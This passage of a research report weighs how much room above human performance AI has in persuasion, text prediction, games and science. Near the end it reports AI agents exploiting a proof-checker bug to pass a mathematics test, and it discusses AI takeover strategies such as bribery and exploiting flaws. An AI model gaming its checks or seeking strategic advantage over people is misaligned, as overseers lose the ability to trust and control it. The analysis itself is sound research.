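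The AI's advantage came mainly from its speed. It wrote 294 words per message and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims strongly predicted persuasive effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

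As in mental arithmetic, the headroom depends on the measure. Humans had at least four points of headroom in changing opinions during a 14-minute text chat, but the experiment found none in changing them with a given number of words in a given time. This may also explain why bigger models helped so little in the earlier study, where each model could send only one message.

Coaching did little to close the gap. The debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. Professional Go players improved once they could study superhuman programs, but they had years to do it and could copy a program's moves without having to type faster.

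Most of the effect had worn off at a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points. Human persuaders may have far less room to improve at changing opinions permanently, or lasting change may need repeated conversations, which nobody tested.

The rating scale sets a very loose upper limit on persuasion. A person who starts at 40 can't move up by more than 60 points, and the AI's average effect was about 14. The AI's lead over other persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with high agreement, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move.

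All these conversations were in text and between strangers. A human persuader might do much better in person, or as the listener's friend or doctor. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so people couldn't use prepared answers as they might in a real campaign.

### Persuading people to act against their interests

People can change their opinion about a government policy without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about people acting against their own interests, such as an employee who gives a stranger the company's passwords. They warned in the essay that tests of persuasion often don't measure this. One study they criticised asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly.

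The last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues has the same limitation. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, over three times as much. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither had a detectable effect on donations.

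The donation experiment shows that AI's advantage extends from changing opinions to prompting small actions with real money. It is also some evidence that skilled people are not generally near the limit of persuasion. But someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity may be doing what they want, and would probably not regret it the next day. The experiment does not show that the same AI could talk them out of their savings.

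A research ethics board would be unlikely to approve a direct test, because people would have to lose something that matters to them. Fraud statistics might help, but they seldom show how many people a fraudster approached or whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. The narrow prediction about persuasion therefore remains untested, though the broader claim behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025.

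The irreducible error is also less clearly defined in persuasion than in forecasting. What someone will agree to may vary with their mood or experience, as an election's outcome varies with events nobody can foresee. But a persuader can influence the outcome, which a forecaster usually can't. A refusal could mean that no argument would have worked or that the persuader didn't find the right one.

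### Guessing the next letter

Estimates for text prediction go back much further. Shannon's figure of about one bit per letter, used earlier in this report for typists, comes from experiments he published in 1951. He showed people part of a text and had them guess the next letter until they got it right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the guesser got 79 right on the first try.

Shannon used the number of guesses to calculate bounds on the information in each letter. Suppose a guesser is right on the first try 80% of the time and on the second try otherwise. Every letter might be an 80–20 choice between two candidates, in which case each letter would carry 0.72 bits of information. Or 60% of letters might be certain and the other 40% equally likely to be either of two candidates, which would produce the same guessing record but an average of only 0.4 bits per letter. With 100 letters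 of context, Shannon's experiments gave a range from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

The upper figure holds for that text no matter how good the guessers were, because better guessers could only lower it. The lower figure assumes that people rank the possible letters perfectly, so the true value could be even lower if they don't.

Language models later got well below 1.3 bits per character. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, to compress a billion characters from Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, or about 0.66 bits per character, not counting the model itself. The comparison with Shannon's guessers is unfair because the file contains repetitive formatting and the model may have seen many of the articles in training.

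*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compares people and models more directly. The researchers had both predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web, and measured how often the first guess was right and how much probability each gave to the right token. People did worse on both measures than even small models such as GPT-2-large, released in 2019.

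Part of the models' lead may come from memory. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that language models can store more general knowledge than people, so the comparison doesn't show that they reason better. For example, a model trained on a thousand local news reports may have stored the name of a small town's mayor, which a better thinker who hasn't read them could only guess. People also never practise predicting tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how well they could do with training.

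### The fitted floor

Since nobody can calculate how predictable text is, researchers estimate the limit from how models improve with size. They measure loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the curve

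loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it trained on. The last two terms shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow, leaving a floor of 1.69. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion tokens, they come to 0.08 and 0.16, so by this formula it was about 0.25 above the floor.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve to data recovered from the original paper and got a floor of 1.82. That puts Chinchilla only 0.16 above the floor, so the refit removed over a third of the model's estimated headroom. At roughly four characters per token, the two floors come to about 0.6 and 0.66 bits per character. Both are close to Shannon's lower figure, but the texts are too different for this to mean much.

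A fitted floor is also a forecast of where one method will stop improving. Like the estimates of perfect chess from draw rates, it has the weakness of extending a curve far beyond the data. A different kind of model might follow a curve with a lower floor, and novels will have a different floor from computer code.

The most recent series comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which measures models on the company's own code instead of English prose. It gives a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.8 means 45%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that one model reached about 0.76, and that OpenAI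 acknowledges the lowest achievable value is unknown.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier pace and about one at the later pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays doubts about the series, including a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens and the small size of the test set. If the acceleration is real, the slow progress before 2026 was not a sign that the loss was close to its lowest possible value.

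### What a win over humans shows

As in chess, an AI's lead over people gives only a minimum for how much people could improve. Suppose human forecasters average 0.22 on the Brier score, where lower is better, and an AI averages 0.21. If the irreducible error is 0.21, no forecaster can do better than the AI. If better research could bring the score down to 0.17, the AI has made only a fifth of the possible improvement. The AI and human scores are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show how much improvement remains.

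Progress after AI overtakes people is better evidence of how far humans fall short of the best possible score than the overtaking itself. Language models were already better than people at predicting text by 2019 and were still improving in 2026, so human performance was far below the limit. AI forecasters drew level with people only a few months ago. They may not pull ahead as language models did, because the people they matched were among the best of many thousands who had practised forecasting, while hardly anyone has practised predicting tokens.

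## Whether the measurements separate saturated domains from open ones

Nobody can calculate the best possible way to run a company, win a war or cure a disease. People therefore have to argue about how much extra intelligence would help from general features of these tasks, such as how far ahead someone must plan or how long an experiment takes. We can test some of these arguments on tasks where we know roughly how far people fall short of the best possible performance.

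### Arguments about domains nobody has measured

Yudkowsky argues that almost all real-world domains are rich because so many things in the world affect one another. Someone playing chess at a real table can choose a move likely to fool their particular opponent. They can also annoy or bribe the opponent, pay off the referees, or swap two pieces while nobody is looking. We can always add another trick to the list, so we can't be sure we have thought of every way to win.

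For this reason, Yudkowsky counts a domain as rich if, for all we know, it might contain such strategies. He suggests assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence could find strategies we can neither foresee nor rule out. His only exceptions are machines with extremely narrow options, such as one that can only report whether a mathematical statement is provable. Those odds are a good reason to be careful with a superintelligence, but they don't measure how much better its strategies would be than ours.

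In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that better information processing gives less advantage the further ahead a plan reaches. A sophisticated forecast can beat a simple one by a wide margin over a short period, but further ahead the errors of both grow until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but a company can judge a ten-year strategy only by carrying it out.

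Barak and Edelman's main data are scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 but earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

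Doctors are also far below that level, so by the same test information processing wouldn't be the key to medicine either. Among chief executives, scores rise with company size, from an average of 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 in medium-sized ones and 0.85 in the largest, where pay is nearly three times as high as in the smallest. These figures fit the idea that intelligence helps with long-range decisions but that companies also need other traits, which the cleverest people may lack. They can't show how a mind far outside the human range would perform.

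Barak and Edelman also point out that an AI with long-term plans of its own would face people who have AI engineers and advisers. Grace makes the same argument about art. An AI that makes pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one with the tools of late 2022. The argument depends on people being able to trust their AI tools to work against another AI.

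Although Grace guesses there is a lot of headroom, she describes what the world might look like if there isn't. Advertisements would get much better, but customers would soon learn to resist them. Better commercial decisions would add some value, but most products would already be nearly as useful as they could be. Science would have a brief golden age and then slow down as the easy discoveries ran out, except in fields where thinking had been the main bottleneck.

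In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that could limit the value of intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent unpredictability, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. More intelligence adds little when one of these is the bottleneck, just as an air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. For example, cells in a dish grow no faster for a clever biologist, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.

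Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because intelligent researchers can build a bigger particle accelerator or find a way to replace an animal experiment with one on cells. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

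Amodei's best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial mechanism since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay suggests that ideas were scarcer than data. However, the right idea is much easier to pick out in hindsight, and biologists at the time knew of many other mechanisms that never became tools. The tenfold increase is Amodei's judgement, and nobody has measured anything like it.

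Genewein, Franklin and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, at least if many systems can work together (*From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind, June 2026, later revised). They list limits that would still apply, including the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, and the time real experiments take. But they point out that such limits seldom settle whether a particular achievement, such as stopping human ageing, is possible.

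No AI will ever play provably perfect chess, but this hardly matters in practice, because engines play extremely well with approximate methods. A limit on how good an approximation can be would be more useful, but often we can learn it only by finding approximations and testing them.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss AIXI, a mathematical definition of the best possible learner. It gets the highest average score over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI, though programs can approximate it. Like the Landauer limit for chips, it is an upper bound, and we can't tell from it how close a real machine can get.

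They consider one possible ceiling near the human level, which they call the abstraction barrier, though nobody knows whether it exists. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out. A model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton, would probably not discover general relativity. Individual AI systems might therefore stall when they run out of human concepts, even if large groups of them could go further.

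The AI achievements to date that Genewein and colleagues list don't contradict Barak and Edelman. For example, AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. People can judge such work when it is finished, and none of it required a strategy that took years to produce results.

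Chaos and computational hardness limit performance in different ways. Chaos makes small errors in the data grow until a forecast is useless, while a hard computation has an exact answer that takes too many steps to find.

### Signs that little is left to gain

If saturated domains shared some visible feature, we could look for it in domains that nobody has measured. A small number of possible positions is not a reliable sign of saturation, although it fits tic-tac-toe, which has 765. The chess ending of king and queen against king and rook has only four pieces, and so at most 64^4, or about 17 million, positions, but Browne, a grandmaster, failed to win it in time at his first attempt. Checkers has more than ten trillion times as many positions as that ending, yet Tinsley hardly ever lost a game. Practice seems to matter more than the number of positions, since checkers players understood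 their usual openings much better than rare endings.

A wide margin for drawing is another possible sign that a domain is saturated. If players can make many concessions and still draw, better play should soon stop changing the result. This fits checkers between top players and chess between engines. But in Nine Men's Morris, which is a draw with perfect play, a program won far more games by aiming for difficult draws than by treating all draws alike. Better play therefore stops changing the result only when both players know how to hold the draw.

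When most of a forecaster's error is irreducible, its score can't improve much, but small improvements can still matter a great deal. According to the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, nearly nine-tenths of Chinchilla's loss was irreducible, so text prediction looks almost saturated by that measure. Yet GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3.5, even though its loss was only 0.08 lower by OpenAI's figures.

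Being close to a physical limit is a more reliable sign of saturation, but only for one kind of device, and the task itself may still be open. The eye sees nearly as much detail as the width of its pupil allows, but a telescope can see more because its opening is wider. Silicon solar cells are close to their limit, but cells with an added layer of another material have passed that limit.

### Signs that much is left to gain

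A machine that thinks faster than people will get proportionally more done only if thinking takes up most of the time. Suppose researchers take ten years to develop a new drug, spending two years deciding what to do and eight waiting for cells, animals and patients. If they thought a hundred times faster, the project would still take just over eight years. To save more time, they would also have to shorten the waiting, as Amodei expects them to.

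In online persuasion, by contrast, a conversation lasts only minutes, and the AI's advantage came mainly from its speed.

A domain looks more open when a larger device can do what a better small one can't. Telescopes and gravitational wave detectors owe most of their advantage to size. Brains can't grow like this, but an AI's owners can run more copies of it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the historical rate. Training that many more people would take years, while starting twenty times as many copies of an AI researcher might take only hours if the owners could borrow computers from other work.

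But extra researchers help only if they can divide up the work. Grace notes that building the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, a million copies of an AI will have to wait just as people do. Amodei thinks many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent enough to pursue at the same time.

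The ability to overcome a handicap is the best of these signs, partly because draws are less likely to hide it. The same test works outside games. Superforecasters matched regular forecasters while predicting events 240 days further ahead, even though much of the error in forecasting is irreducible. An ideal observer can recognise a word with about 1% of the energy that people need.

Leela's wins without a rook are very weak evidence of how far it is from perfect play, because a match result doesn't measure how much the stronger side could still improve.

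### The size of a gap and its value

The table compares eight of the measured tasks. Chess has three rows because the result depends so much on the measure.

| Performer and task | Measure | Gap to the optimum | Would closing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained player at tic-tac-toe | Result of the game | None | No |
| Tinsley at checkers | Match results | Probably well under 100 rating points | Seldom |
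| AlphaZero at chess, against itself | Draws | Looks small, since 98% of games are drawn | Apparently not |
| Human champion at chess | Rating | At least 700 points | Yes, against an engine |
| Top grandmasters at blitz chess | Handicap | More than a rook | Yes |
| Specialists at no-limit poker | Money per hand | At least 0.147 big blinds | Yes, over many hands |
| Volunteers drawing a route through 120 points | Length of the route | 11% | Yes, it would save a tenth of the distance |
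| Readers recognising words | Energy of the signal | About 100-fold | Only if the words are hard to see |
| Typical enzyme | Speed | Up to 1,000-fold | Usually not, for the cell |
| Superforecasters | Brier score | Unknown | Probably only over many decisions |

Chess is saturated, like checkers, if judged by how often AlphaZero draws against itself, but open if judged by the human champion's rating. Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the best engines are now rated above 3600, which is over 700 points higher than Carlsen's peak. The Elo formula gives the human an expected score of less than 2% at that gap, though the two ratings come from different pools of players. Handicap games also make chess look open.

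These measures are consistent with each other. A champion who learned to play as well as an engine would probably draw games he now loses, but two such players would draw with each other nearly every time. The AlphaZero row needs the word "apparently" because some of those draws may contain undetected mistakes, and the rating of perfect chess is unknown.

The table also shows that the size of a gap doesn't determine how much it matters. A typical enzyme's thousandfold gap may hardly matter to the cell, while a poker specialist who lost 0.147 big blinds a hand would lose nearly $15,000 over 10,000 hands at a $10 big blind.

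The measurements can separate saturated tasks from open ones, but only after we choose the measure, the opponent and the conditions. We could not have sorted the table correctly using any one of the signs alone.

### Tasks chosen because people can measure them

These tasks may also be a poor guide to the rest of the world. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". In chess and Go, for example, both players can see the whole board, while managers and generals have to act on incomplete information.

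Barak and Edelman point out two more differences. Chess has few legal moves, and a program can go back to an earlier position and try something else. This makes learning much easier. Suppose every step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. A program that hasn't learned to avoid them will get through 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can make that many attempts, but a company can't repeat the last ten years.

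It isn't clear which way this selection distorts the results. Games simple enough for researchers to find the optimum probably have less room for surprising strategies, so they may make headroom look smaller than it usually is. But games also give quick, clear feedback, so they may make outperforming people look easier for machines than it usually is.

The evidence covers eyes, enzymes, word recognition, political persuasion and questions about oil prices as well as games. In some of these domains, including some games, people had reason to think they were near a limit before anyone could check. Professional Go play and the record for touching spheres in 11 dimensions both hardly changed for decades and then improved, which shows that a long period without progress is weak evidence of a ceiling, including in domains that nobody has measured.

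We also can't conclude from these cases that stagnant fields usually have a lot of room to improve, because people are more likely to write about a broken record than about one that nobody can improve. Experts were also sometimes right, as when checkers and Othello players long expected perfect play to end in a draw.

Measuring performance will get harder as AI systems improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that most current tests compare AI answers with human ones, which doesn't work once the AI is better than the people who wrote the answers. Researchers can still compare two superhuman programs by having them compete, as in chess, but nobody has a practical way to measure superhuman ability in general.

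### Small gaps that matter and large ones that don't

One reader of Grace's article objected that AI doesn't need much headroom to cause great disruption. An AI only slightly better at business than people could out-compete most of them almost at once. For example, if two builders bid for the same contracts and customers always choose the lower price, a builder who can work 1% more cheaply than the other can win every contract.

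Grace's point about lawsuits is a partial reply. If both builders can buy the same AI, neither gains an advantage, and their customers save about 1%. A small lead is therefore most valuable when rivals can't copy it. Even if they can, whoever holds it could do a lot of damage before they catch up, particularly in a war.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, explain why even an enormous lead in intelligence might be worth little. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which they can't. Better teaching materials, for example, still need a teacher who can deliver them and a suitable classroom. They also know of no recipe that can make food dramatically more enjoyable.

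Their model combines the two kinds of work in a standard economic formula. In one simple version,

output = 2PI / (P + I),

where P is the amount of physical work and I is the amount of intelligence work. If both are 1, output is 1. Doubling I raises output to 1.33, and increasing it tenfold raises output to 1.82. But however large I becomes, output never reaches 2 unless P increases as well.

This version treats the two kinds of work as complements, so more of one makes the other more useful. The result is very different if they can easily replace each other. For example, if output equals ((√P + √I)/2)² and P stays at 1, output is 4.3 when I is 10 and about 30 when I is 100, and it has no upper limit as I increases.

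The saturation therefore comes from an assumption about how well intelligence can replace physical work. Kording and Marinescu use an estimate of how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing, which suggests that the two are complements. Nobody has measured this directly for advanced AI. Even if they are right, intelligence could still help people increase P, perhaps by designing better robots. In the first version, doubling P would double the maximum output, so the ceiling would last only as long as physical work was hard to expand. Amodei makes the same point about bottlenecks in biology.

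### A ceiling on one task when another is available

A ceiling on one task also doesn't limit an agent that can do something else instead. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the proof-checking program that let it replace a conjecture with one that was trivial to prove. Other agents copied the trick, while some reported the cheating and organised a boycott.

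The agents couldn't exceed this task's ceiling by doing mathematics, but they passed the test by changing the task, like Yudkowsky's chess player who swaps the pieces. The experiment is therefore some evidence that even a carefully limited task can be part of a richer domain.

A reader made a similar objection to Barak and Edelman: an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so they would have to show that no such strategy exists. Their argument about prediction is a reason to doubt that elaborate plans would work, but it can't rule out every plan, because a simple one that exploits one overlooked weakness may not need accurate forecasts.

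However, alternative strategies also have limits. A bribe works only on someone who will accept it, and an attack on a computer needs a flaw to exploit, like the one in the experiment's checking program. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use AI to prove that much more of their software is secure, which would remove some of these opportunities. People can fix flaws only if they find them, and they may depend on other AI systems to find them.

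The number of alternatives matters too. Suppose an agent has ten ways to reach a goal, and each has a 90% chance of being saturated. If the chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one way is open. So even if most domains are saturated, it could be wrong to expect little from an agent that can choose among them. But if all ten ways depend on the same bottleneck, such as one slow experiment, the chance that any of them is open is only 10%.
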